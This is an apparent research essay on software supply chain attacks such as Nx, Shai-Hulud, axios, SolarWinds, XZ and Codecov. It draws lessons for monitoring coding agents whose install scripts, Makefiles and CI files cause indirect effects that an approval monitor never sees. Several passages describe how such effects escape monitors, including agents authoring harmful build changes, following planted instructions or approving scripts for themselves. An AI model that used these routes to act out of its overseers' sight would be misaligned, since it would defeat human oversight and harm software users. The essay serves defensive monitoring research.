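# What software supply chain attacks teach about monitoring the indirect actions of coding agents

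## How one command comes to run other code

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before people use it: its own source code, the third-party packages it relies on, the tools that assemble it and the channels that deliver it. A software supply chain attack corrupts one of those inputs, harming everyone who depends on it. The best-known cases are SolarWinds in 2020 and XZ in 2024. Most victims of such attacks do nothing unusual. They run an install or accept an update, and code they have never looked at carries out the attack.

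Coding agents now run many of the same commands. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running commands and testing the result until a programming task is done. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first such systems to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. It cites an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026.

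The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes one turn of the loop, in which the model reads the conversation so far and proposes a tool call with concrete arguments. The harness then executes the call and adds the result to the conversation. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites documentation that describes Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

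This division lets an observer see all of the agent's requests, since they pass through the harness. A monitor is a person, a rule or another model that reads an agent's actions and can flag or block them. When an action needs approval, the request is for one command or tool call, the entry command. Its effects are the changes and contacts it causes when run, such as writing a file, reading a credential or opening a network connection, and even a two-word command can have thousands of them.

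### An install, a build and a first run

Suppose an agent is working on a JavaScript application and proposes `npm install`. The harness gets permission and starts npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. Without further commands, npm reads the project's manifest, `package.json`, which lists the third-party code the project depends on, called its dependencies. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own, and npm downloads them all from a registry, the server where authors publish packages.

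The agent may well have chosen the dependencies too. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning a package. Without the researchers' tool, Claude Opus 5.5 declared the package the researchers had in mind in 146 of 180 runs.

Downloading a package does not normally run its code, but installing it can. A package may contain install scripts (also called install hooks), which the package manager runs automatically during installation. npm's *scripts* documentation page gives only one valid use for `preinstall` and `install` scripts, compilation that has to happen on the user's own machine, and advises authors to avoid them otherwise. Even when a package declares no install script, npm has by default started a compiler if the package contains a file called `binding.gyp`.

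For most of npm's history, these scripts ran for every dependency, however deep in the tree. Version 12 changed this in July 2026. It runs neither dependency scripts nor the implicit compilation unless the project allows them, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). According to npm's current documentation, an install now skips the scripts and ends by listing the packages they belong to. A developer can then approve packages one by one, and each approval normally covers only the version installed at the time.

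GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes the new default as a block on scripts "from dependencies", so it does not cover a project's own scripts. A plain `npm install` runs up to seven of these, from `preinstall` to `postprepare`. The package manager pnpm also runs the install scripts of each project in the workspace. Coding agents routinely edit the files that contain these scripts.

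Next the agent proposes `npm run build`. A build step turns source code into the program that is shipped, but the word `build` here is only a label that npm looks up in `package.json`. npm passes the line it finds there to the shell, and also runs any scripts labelled `prebuild` and `postbuild`. Similarly, Rust's build tool, Cargo, looks for a file called `build.rs` even if the manifest does not mention one. According to Rust's *Build Scripts*, Cargo compiles and runs that file before it compiles anything else in the package. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points to similar documented mechanisms in Python packaging, Docker, Git and the editor VS Code.

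The build produces an artefact, the file that users install. When someone starts the program, the ordinary code inside its dependencies runs too, with whatever access the program has. Tests often run some of that code earlier, because importing a package executes code from it.

At any of these points, the code may behave differently from one run to the next. Most of this conditional behaviour, which appears only on certain machines, on certain dates or with certain inputs, is harmless. For example, npm passes each script the name of the current stage so that one script can serve several stages. But because behaviour can vary, one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

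Defenders have built checks around this path. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source and which build system produced an artefact. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework for software production, rests largely on it. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party can recreate an identical artefact, bit for bit, by building the same source in the same way. Both checks concern the link between source and artefact. A cooldown is a waiting period before a newly published package version may be installed, which gives others time to notice a problem. The technical blogger Robert reports that pnpm has imposed a 24-hour cooldown by default since April 2026. None of these checks examines what the code does when it runs, which is where indirect actions occur.

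### What counts as indirect

An indirect action is an effect that an agent causes through code or configuration that its entry command does not show. An effect is indirect if predicting it requires another file, such as a manifest, a script or a dependency. The command `rm -r build` does not show how `rm` works internally, but anyone who knows `rm` can tell from the command that it deletes a directory, so that effect is direct. Whether an effect is indirect therefore depends on the entry command, and a single install usually has both direct and indirect effects.

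*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A user asks an agent to remove the build artefacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace this deletes `build/`, a directory the next build will regenerate. In another, the same command deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's recorded history. The workspaces differ only in their Makefile, the file that contains the instructions for `make`. GNU's manual page *Phony Targets* explains that a target like `clean` is just a name for a recipe. By convention the recipe removes generated files, but nothing enforces this. A monitor that sees only the command gets identical input in both workspaces. The deletion is indirect in both, even when it does what the user wanted.

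The effects of an approved install can be slightly harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues had an agent install the dependencies of Vite, a JavaScript build tool, at a fixed revision. The approved command triggered a `postinstall` script, which started `simple-git-hooks`, a utility that sets up scripts for Git to run at moments such as a commit. Afterwards, the workspace contained a new file, `node_modules/.modules.yaml`, that was not in the record of the approval. Starting the utility was an indirect action, because the command does not name that program. It is less clear whether writing the file was one, because anyone familiar with package managers expects an install to write into `node_modules`, and Zhang and colleagues found that general knowledge of the command was enough to predict a file effect. Writing an arbitrary file somewhere else would clearly have been an indirect action.

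An agent's edit can also cause code to run later. Many projects keep their build steps in a file in the repository, and a server runs them after each change. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of a `cloudbuild.yaml` file that Google Cloud Build executes. Suppose an agent edits such a file today and the server runs it tomorrow. A monitor that reads the edit can see every new line, but at that point only a file has changed. When the server runs the steps, perhaps using credentials that the agent never held, the most recent entry command may be a bare `git push`, which contains none of those lines. Whatever the server does is indirect relative to that push.

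Even a careful reading of the edit may not show a reviewer what code will run. In the tasks that Sharma and colleagues set for GitHub Actions, a service of this kind, both agents wrote references such as `actions/checkout@v4` in every run. The label `v4` can move from one release to the next, so the server may download different code tomorrow from what a reviewer could have looked up today.

Zhang and colleagues would not count tomorrow's build, because their narrower boundary closes when the launched workflow ends, falls quiet or reaches another request that needs separate approval. That suits their purpose of comparing one approval with one execution. For monitoring an agent over a whole task, it seems better to include later effects, because otherwise a monitor could fail to attribute an effect to the agent merely because it happened later. Wu and colleagues take a similar view when they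 instruct their automated approver to look for delayed behaviour, which a command sets up now but which runs only when somebody next installs, builds, commits or starts something.

The definition doesn't refer to intent. An agent that types the wrong directory after `rm -r` has made a mistake through a direct action. An indirect action need not be deceptive either, since deception requires a false or misleading account of what is going on, and `make clean` may honestly describe what the agent is trying to do. Zhang and colleagues state formally that ordinary tool behaviour and an attacker's interference produce the same gap between a command and its effects, and differ only in who controls the hidden source. Handing work to a second agent is also different, because the second agent proposes its own tool calls, which its harness can show to a monitor, while a Makefile recipe runs without any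 further proposal.

### Carrier, accidental cause and author

Knowing that an effect was indirect doesn't tell us how the agent came to be involved. The agent may have run someone else's hidden code, for example by installing a malicious package that then did what the attacker intended. Sharma and colleagues describe a weakness specific to agents. A model sometimes invents a package name, and an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. More generally, *Authority Is Not a String* treats everything that originates in the repository or in command output as untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor can change.

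An accidental cause is an agent that triggers harm nobody planned. An agent that runs `make clean` in the wrong workspace is an accidental cause if the recipe is careless rather than malicious, even if the agent wrote the recipe itself.

An author is an agent that writes code or configuration in order to cause the effect it produces. To learn whether coding agents could reproduce the patterns of supply chain attacks, we have to look at authors. Carriers matter a great deal for everyday security, but they only show that agents can be victims of existing attacks.

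Real cases will not always fit neatly into one category. Wu and colleagues' threat model includes agents redirected by untrusted text. If such an agent follows a planted instruction to alter a build file, it makes the change itself but serves someone else's purpose. The altered file looks the same to a monitor whether the purpose was the agent's own or someone else's, so a method that catches one case has a fair chance of catching the other.

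### Already inside

One large difference between supply chain attacks and the agent case is that an outside attacker has to get in first. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists known attacks by their point of entry: intruders compromised the PHP project's own Git server, someone with leaked credentials uploaded a tampered file to the storage that Codecov's users downloaded from, and an impostor published a package whose name resembled Browserify's. Each way in can leave evidence unrelated to what the malicious code does, such as an odd login, the use of a stolen key or a name one letter off.

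A coding agent skips all this. Its user started it in the right workspace and gave it the write access it needs to do the job. Its commits are genuine, and provenance for the resulting artefact would correctly name the official repository and build system. SLSA's *Build* defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and traces provenance no further back. A commit that an agent wrote and no person read does not meet that definition, although it occupies the same place in the supply chain.

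The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some supply chain attackers were insiders, or became insiders. A contractor with repository access at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor, and the person behind the XZ attack had earned a maintainer's rights. SLSA counts unauthorised changes by authorised people among the threats to source code, and its remedy is to have two people review changes, "even changes authored by robots". An agent's access is also limited. Permission to edit a repository does not include permission to log in to the build server or publish to the registry. An agent that tried to do either would face some of the outsider's problems, unless a file it can edit already controls what the server runs.

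So the parts of the record about break-ins are of limited use against an author with legitimate access. The more promising parts are those where investigators noticed the code itself, through a file that should not have been there, an unexplained connection or an artefact that did not match its source.

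## Scripts that run during installation

Some packages don't work until a program has run on the machine that will use them. The password library bcrypt contains code that a compiler has to translate for a specific processor and operating system, and the browser-testing tool Playwright needs browsers that are distributed separately. Install scripts do this sort of compiling and downloading.

npm had a practical reason to run the scripts of indirect dependencies too. A developer who installs a web framework may not know that, four levels down, it relies on a compiled database driver. If npm had run scripts only for the packages that the project itself names, the driver would have been unusable and the framework would have failed. But this also meant that anyone able to publish a new version of any package in the tree could run a program on every machine that installed it, with the permissions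 of whoever ran the install.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it and of several related packages. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account on behalf of the maintainers, describes how the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub to steal its npm token, a credential that lets a program publish in the project's name. The malicious versions ran a `postinstall` script that searched the machine for sensitive data and tried to use any AI tools it found, such as Claude and Gemini. The script then uploaded the results to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

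Anyone reviewing the victim's command history would have seen an ordinary install. A review of the package itself could have found the script, which ran a file with the harmless-sounding name `telemetry.js`, and the release's lack of build provenance. Nx's release pipeline normally attached provenance, but npm also installs packages that lack it.

The first malicious release came out at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time, according to the copy of the maintainers' advisory in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*. The first GitHub issue about it came at 8:30 p.m., according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, and npm had removed the main packages by 10:44 p.m. Two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning. Strumpflohner credits the missing provenance with the detection but also thanks community members for raising the alarm. Since the versions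 without provenance were available for almost two hours before anyone opened an issue, its absence seems to have helped more with the diagnosis. It showed the maintainers at once that the releases had not come from their pipeline.

The script ran only on Linux and macOS, so a trial install on Windows would have looked clean. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) also describes a second stage two days later, which made public more than 5,500 private repositories belonging to over 400 users and organisations.

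### The worms of September and November 2025

The Nx attackers published each malicious version themselves. Less than three weeks later, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) appeared on npm. When it found npm credentials on a victim's machine, it added itself to the packages that the victim maintained and published new versions of them. It put stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories named Shai-Hulud, which became the worm's name.

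Ampcus Cyber's *500+ npm Packages Poisoned in Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* dates the first compromises to the evening of 14 September. The security company Socket disclosed the attack the next day, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including some from the security vendor CrowdStrike. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the figure at over 500 in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). A reviewer would have seen a new version of a familiar package, published from the usual account. CISA told organisations to check their lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, because an infected package could be many levels below the dependencies a project listed directly.

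A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, spread on 24 November through `preinstall` scripts. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 affected packages, with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. Two affected companies later described what they saw internally.

At Postman, which makes tools for testing web interfaces, an automated build ran the install command, rather than a person. The build started at 9 p.m. Pacific time in a repository without a proper lockfile, so it installed the newest version of a dependency, which was infected. The build also had access to a publishing token, and within fifteen minutes the worm had used the token to publish infected versions of 17 Postman packages. Staff reported the odd publishing activity about three hours after the build began, according to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*.

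The software company Trigger.dev took about nineteen hours to notice an attack that began when one of its engineers ran a command that started `pnpm install`. The installation finished without a warning because the malicious script had moved its work to a background process and returned at once. Overnight, someone used the engineer's stolen credentials to copy the company's repositories. The company noticed the next afternoon, when a Slack channel filled with notices of overwritten branches, all falsely attributed to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Amazon's cloud service also alerted the company after detecting the malware's pattern of requests for stored secrets. Trigger.dev never identified the package responsible, partly because the engineer may have deleted the project directory by then.

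Both companies noticed what the attackers did with the stolen credentials, but neither reports noticing anything wrong with the install itself. A monitor that read only the engineer's commands would have done no better, and it might well have stopped when the install ended, while the background process was still running.

These attacks were also unusually easy to notice. Datadog Security Labs could estimate the damage by searching public GitHub records for the fixed description that the worm gave its repositories, and found over 14,000 such repositories. Malware that sent what it found somewhere private would have left fewer traces, so victims would probably take longer than three or nineteen hours to notice a careful attacker.

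### The waves of 2026

The following year, attackers made their releases harder to tell from legitimate ones. On 31 March 2026, they published two malicious versions of axios, a web request library with 101 million weekly downloads. According to the maintainer's post-mortem, quoted by Openwall (2026), the attackers gained control of the lead maintainer's computer through a social engineering campaign that lasted about two weeks and included a fake Slack workspace and an online meeting.

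The visible change to axios was small. Datadog Security Labs compared one of the malicious versions with its predecessor and found an added dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, and a removed script. The harmful install script was in the new dependency, so a reviewer comparing the axios manifests would have seen no sign of it except an unfamiliar package name. According to Endor Labs, the attackers had published a clean version of `plain-crypto-js` about 18 hours earlier so that scanners would not flag the package as brand new.

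Checking afterwards was even less useful. The United Nations University (UNU) warned that the installed copy of `plain-crypto-js` would show a clean manifest with no install script, so the files left on disk were misleading about what had run. A better clue was that the versions on npm had no matching release on GitHub, which Willison (2026) pointed out the same day in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*. npm removed both versions within about three and a half hours.

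Provenance had helped to expose the Nx releases, but it did not help with TanStack, a family of web development libraries. On 11 May an attacker abused the project's automated build system to obtain a short-lived publishing credential, then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The versions were signed and had provenance, and Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) notes that they counted as legitimate releases on npm. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company StepSecurity publicly identified them within 20 minutes. That was much faster than in the Nx case, and the alarm again came from outside the project.

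The largest wave, ChainDrop, began on 4 August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library. They pushed malicious files to keyv's main branch and immediately made a release, which therefore had valid provenance. The worm then spread to more than 400 packages. A Russian-language news post, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), puts the total at 2,212 malicious releases.

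Reviewers of many of these packages would have seen only a routine patch release. Microsoft, which published an analysis on the day the attack began, found that many of the releases had no corresponding commit, tag or pull request in the source repository. It also reported that unauthorised patch releases of hundreds of packages from unrelated publishers appeared in quick succession, a pattern that no single project could have seen. The malware stopped on Russian-language systems. On developers' machines it continued in the background, but on build servers it stayed inside the running job, where it could reach the job's credentials.

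The attacks have continued since. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported another compromised package on 8 October. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) says that with this year's worms, the install "finishes cleanly" and most developers never notice.

### A committed list of approvals

pnpm stopped running dependency scripts by default in January 2025, and npm followed with version 12 on 8 July 2026. npm keeps a project's approvals in `package.json`, and GitHub (2026) advises developers to commit the updated file to the repository.

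This lets people review part of an install. Previously, a package deep in the dependency tree could gain an install script without any change to the project's own manifest. Now someone has to add a line with the package's name and, normally, its version, and a colleague can question that line before merging it. The list also records refusals, which npm keeps in force even if someone later approves everything else at once.

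The tool has two weak points. A single command approves every pending script, and a separate option omits version numbers from approvals, so they also cover future releases. If a project had used this option for axios's new dependency, it would have had no protection from the next malicious version.

npm's command for reviewing install scripts gives even a careful reviewer little information. According to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026), it lists the packages and the command that each script runs, but doesn't show whether the script contacts the network, reads environment variables or writes outside its own directory. A contributor has proposed a report that would show these things and flag scripts that have changed since the last approval. Without such a report, approving a script means trusting a short command whose effects are mostly indirect. A coding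 agent that can edit `package.json` can also add the approval itself unless a separate rule prevents this.

The new default also breaks some packages. An install that skips a script still counts as successful, so if the script was supposed to compile a module, the program fails later, when it tries to load the missing module. Gooding lists the image library sharp, the database library better-sqlite3 and bcrypt among the packages that need approval, along with packages that download large programs, such as Playwright and Electron. An optional setting turns the skipped script into an immediate error, which suits automated builds. Without it, a developer or agent may face a confusing failure some time after the install and be tempted to approve everything to fix it.

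Some of this breakage is avoidable. Darcy Clarke used to lead the team behind npm's command-line tool. The company he now runs, vlt, recommends distributing ready-compiled files as optional dependencies, an approach the build tool esbuild popularised. If more authors did this, fewer packages would need scripts, and each remaining approval would stand out more.

Version 12 also no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the developer allows it. According to GitHub, a Git dependency could previously include a configuration file that replaced the Git program, and so run code even when the developer had turned scripts off.

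### Other ways to start the code

The new default would have stopped much of what happened in these campaigns. Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time. The analytics company PostHog distributed its code both as npm packages and as a snippet that websites load in the browser. ilert's *Postmortem Library* records that the November attack did not affect users of the snippet because the worm relied on npm's install scripts.

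But blocking scripts by default protects only those who have upgraded. ChainDrop began four weeks after npm 12 came out and still relied mainly on `preinstall` scripts, presumably because enough machines were running older versions. The year before, when Trigger.dev's engineer ran the malicious install, pnpm had been blocking scripts by default for ten months, but the company moved to a version with that default only afterwards.

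On a machine that has upgraded, npm 12 also blocks a route that attackers had used before its release to get around narrower defences. In the attacks known as Miasma, the packages declared no scripts, and the attackers' code ran during the compilation that a `binding.gyp` file triggers. Gooding reports that this got past scanners that checked only the manifest's script fields.

The package `indexed-btree` needed neither. It imitated `sorted-btree`, a legitimate library that keeps data in order. Its malicious loader was in the method that stores an item, so it ran when a program used the library as advertised. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that the package appeared on 18 June and had millions of downloads. The campaign, which included at least ten other packages, may have earned the attackers about €230,000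 in cryptocurrency.

The package had no install script for a reviewer to approve or for npm 12 to block. The security company Checkmarx exposed it by analysing its code, and the news report appeared on 22 September, three months after the first upload. That is much longer than TanStack's 20 minutes, but the trigger is probably not the only reason for the difference. Security companies watch the releases of popular projects more closely than a new package from an unknown account. The download figure is a poor measure of harm because automated systems fetch packages that no program ever uses.

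Checkmarx and others read the case as a response to npm's new default. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The first upload came about three weeks before npm 12, but GitHub had already announced the change. Whatever the attackers' reasons, the case shows that blocking an install script leaves the package's code on the machine, where other triggers can still run it.

Ordinary use of a library is only one way to trigger malware after installation. ChainDrop also used stolen GitHub credentials to add configuration files for Claude and VS Code to its victims' repositories. Microsoft warns that activity in either tool could restart the malware long after the original install. Anyone who received the files by updating their copy of a repository could be infected without installing a malicious package. In September, attackers compromised packages from MemTensor on both npm and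 PyPI, the main Python registry. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports that this malware also started only when someone ran the code. By contrast, a compromised release described in Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* had three separate triggers for the install alone.

Blocking install scripts is still worthwhile, because an install script runs on every machine that installs the package, even if the package is deep in the dependency tree and the application never calls it. A loader like the one in `indexed-btree` runs only when a program calls the right function, which in many projects will never happen. With a coding agent, that call may come soon after installation, because an agent usually adds a package in order to use it and often runs the tests next.

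## Tampering during the build

Anyone who read the malicious npm packages could have found the harmful code. Even careful source review helps much less when an attacker tampers with the build, because the build then makes the artefact from something other than the source that people reviewed.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an extreme version in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler that recognised when it was compiling the Unix login program and added a back door that accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and add both tricks to each new copy of itself. He could then delete every trace from the source, because compiling the clean source with the altered compiler still produced an altered compiler.

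Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who run code they don't trust. Every build relies on an earlier program, which somebody built with an even earlier one. The attackers in the three cases below used much simpler methods than Thompson's, but they also relied on the gap between the source code people check and the program they run.

### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

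SolarWinds makes Orion, a suite of network management tools that many large companies and US government agencies use. The company's first timeline, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, begins with suspicious activity in September 2019. A later update moved the break-in back to at least nine months before October 2019. That October, a version of Orion containing the attackers' trial changes went out to customers. The releases from March to June 2020 contained a working back door, which investigators called SUNBURST.

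SolarWinds' developers had nothing unusual to review, because the attackers never changed the source code repository. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes in *SUNSPOT* a malicious program on the build server. While Orion was compiling, the program swapped one source file for an altered copy, and afterwards put the original back. The attackers took care to avoid build errors, which would have made a developer look more closely. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update (Krebs on Security, 2021), so the signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the source.

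The back door was in customers' hands for about nine months before an alert unrelated to Orion's code led to its discovery. In late November 2020 the security company FireEye, itself a customer, looked into a warning that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. That often happens when a popular new phone comes out, so the warning would have been easy to dismiss. FireEye assigned more than 100 people to investigate and traced the intrusion to the Orion update. It published its findings on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

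Others had come close to discovering the attack months earlier. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes reporting by *Wired* that in late May 2020 the US Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion to an unfamiliar system on the internet. Investigators suspected that intruders had exploited a vulnerability in Orion and asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers found no such flaw in their code. Communication stopped in July without an explanation, and a month later the department bought Orion. SolarWinds has also identified two customer support cases that may have been related. It investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but they didn't find the cause either.

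These investigators seem to have been looking for a mistake in Orion that an outsider could exploit. SolarWinds' engineers probably searched their repository, which had never contained the back door. To find it, they would have had to examine the shipped program or compare it with a build made elsewhere.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through the back door. Most customers who tested the update and watched it for a while would therefore have seen little or nothing wrong.

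### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and other programs use its library, liblzma. In February and March 2024 a maintainer known as Jia Tan, who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust, released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 containing a back door. It targeted OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library.

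The attacker split the back door in two. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of it was in the public repository, stored as two compressed test files. The line that triggered it during a build was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributions normally build from.

So a reviewer who read the repository would have seen two new test files and nothing that used them. A compression library needs damaged and odd-looking files for its tests, and people can't read such files anyway, but it was odd that no test in version 5.6.0 used these two. A reviewer who opened the release archive could have found the extra line, but it was in one of the archive's many supporting build files, which people rarely read. GitHub's page for each release also offered an archive that appeared to be generated directly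 from the repository, and that archive did not have the line.

The back door had been public for about five weeks when Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered it. He had noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and eventually traced both symptoms to liblzma. Most distributions that had adopted the new versions had done so only in pre-release systems, so the back door had not yet spread widely.

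The Valgrind errors were an earlier warning. Version 5.6.0 caused them, along with crashes, on some systems. The maintainer discussed the problem on several mailing lists and presented changes in 5.6.1 as fixes, but the changes actually adjusted the back door to stop it from causing the errors. The explanation was plausible and came from someone with a good record, and nobody seems to have pursued it further. Freund had a second symptom that the explanation didn't cover.

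The build added the harmful code to the library only when it targeted 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux machines, used the GNU compiler, and was part of making a Debian or RPM package. Freund thinks the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Even on an affected system, Freund saw no slowdown at first when he started the SSH server by hand.

### Codecov, 2021

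Codecov's service measures how much of a program's code its tests cover. Customers' build servers sent their coverage results with the Bash Uploader, a script that Codecov hosted on its website. Many projects' builds downloaded the current copy and ran it immediately, so each build might run a version that nobody at the customer had seen.

Codecov said in an April 2021 notice that a mistake in how it created a Docker image had let someone extract a credential. Starting on 31 January, that person occasionally used the credential to replace the hosted script with an altered copy. One changed line sent the build server's environment variables, where projects often keep passwords and keys, to an outside address. Codecov's developers saw an unchanged script in their repository, and customers who reviewed their own build files saw the same download command.

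At Codecov, the attacker changed a finished file rather than tampering with Codecov's own build. But the changed file ran inside thousands of other companies' builds, and it differed from the version people could review in the repository.

Nobody noticed for two months. On 1 April a customer calculated the checksum of the downloaded script, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and found that it did not match the one Codecov had published on GitHub. Anyone, including Codecov, could have made the same comparison whenever the altered copy was online, but Codecov began monitoring the script only after the attack. By then the attack had affected other software suppliers. HashiCorp had to replace the key it used to sign its releases because the altered script had exposed it.

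### Rebuilding and comparing

One way to detect tampering is to build the program again somewhere else and check whether the result is the same. Most builds need preparation first, because tools may write the current time or a directory name into the artefact, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. To make a build reproducible, developers remove these differences and record the exact version of every tool.

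A second party can then build the same source with the same tools on a machine that the first party does not control, and compare checksums. If the checksums match, the published artefact is what that source and those tools produce. If they differ, a program such as diffoscope can unpack both artefacts and show where, but somebody still has to work out why, and the cause may be a harmless difference in settings.

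Both parties start from the same source, so if it is malicious, they will get the same malicious artefact. They will probably also use the same compiler, and Thompson's altered compiler would have passed this test.

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to detect that attack. He published the method in 2005 and expanded it in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose we want to know whether a compiler A, which was supposedly built by compiling its own source code *s* with itself, contains anything that didn't come from *s*. To check, we also need an unrelated compiler, T.

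A(*s*) denotes the program that A produces from *s*. We first compile *s* with the unrelated compiler, T, which gives B₁ = T(*s*). B₁ should behave as *s* specifies, but we can't compare its bytes with A's because T translates code differently. So we compile *s* again with B₁, which gives B₂ = B₁(*s*).

If A is honest, then A and B₁ are two translations of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Since A = A(*s*), B₂ should be bit-for-bit identical to A. If A contains hidden additions of Thompson's kind, B₂ will lack them and the comparison will fail. T may have faults of its own, as long as it compiles *s* correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden additions. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The method requires compilers that give the same output every time, but Wheeler used it successfully on the GNU C compiler, and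 it exposed a Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted on purpose.

### Provenance and its limits

Rebuilding takes effort, and outsiders can do it only if the source is public. With build provenance, users instead rely on a signed statement from the service that built the package. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes the process. The build service fetches the source, follows the project's build instructions and calculates a checksum of the finished package. It then puts the checksum, the repository and the instructions it used in the signed statement. A user can check the signature, compare the checksum with that of the downloaded package, and see whether the statement names the expected repository.

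npm uses a format from in-toto, a framework that can also cover a whole series of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of the files that went in and the files that came out, with their checksums. A verifier can then confirm that the files leaving one step were the files entering the next. SLSA grades how far users can rely on a statement. Its lowest build level asks only that provenance exists. At the next, a hosted build service has to sign it, and the highest requires the service to keep builds isolated from each other and the signing key out of their reach.

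Since July 2025, npm has attached provenance automatically when a project uses trusted publishing, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). The project's build service proves its identity to npm for each release, so the project doesn't have to store a long-lived publishing token that somebody could steal. But an attacker who can start the project's own release process also gets valid provenance, as the TanStack and ChainDrop attacks showed. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that on 1 June 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a worm but had valid provenance. The attackers had used a maintainer's account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, where the main branch's protection didn't apply. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports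 another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

All these attackers first had to get into an account or a build system. In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that made this unnecessary. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the GitHub repository's address, which consists of the owner's name and the repository's name. The identity token GitHub sent to npm also included the repository's permanent number, but npm did not check it. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old address and publish new versions of the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom's researcher Golan Myers, who compares this to giving a house key to whoever lives at the address, even after the owner has moved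 away.

The flaw applied only if nobody had yet published a version of the package from that repository, and GitHub permanently retires some popular addresses. Bloom still counted more than 1,500 exposed packages after leaving out addresses that an attacker could not have claimed. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) puts their combined downloads at more than a million a month. Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own, but Myers doesn't know whether anyone has used it against a real target.

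A hijacked release would have come with valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. That repository would have been at the maintainer's old address, so a user who checked the address against an old link would have found a match. The user also could not have checked the release against provenance from earlier releases built there, because the flaw affected only repositories that had none.

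Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes something with it, and the first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. According to Zorz, GitHub has not said whether the fix also covers setups used to publish before the change.

### Which check would have caught which attack

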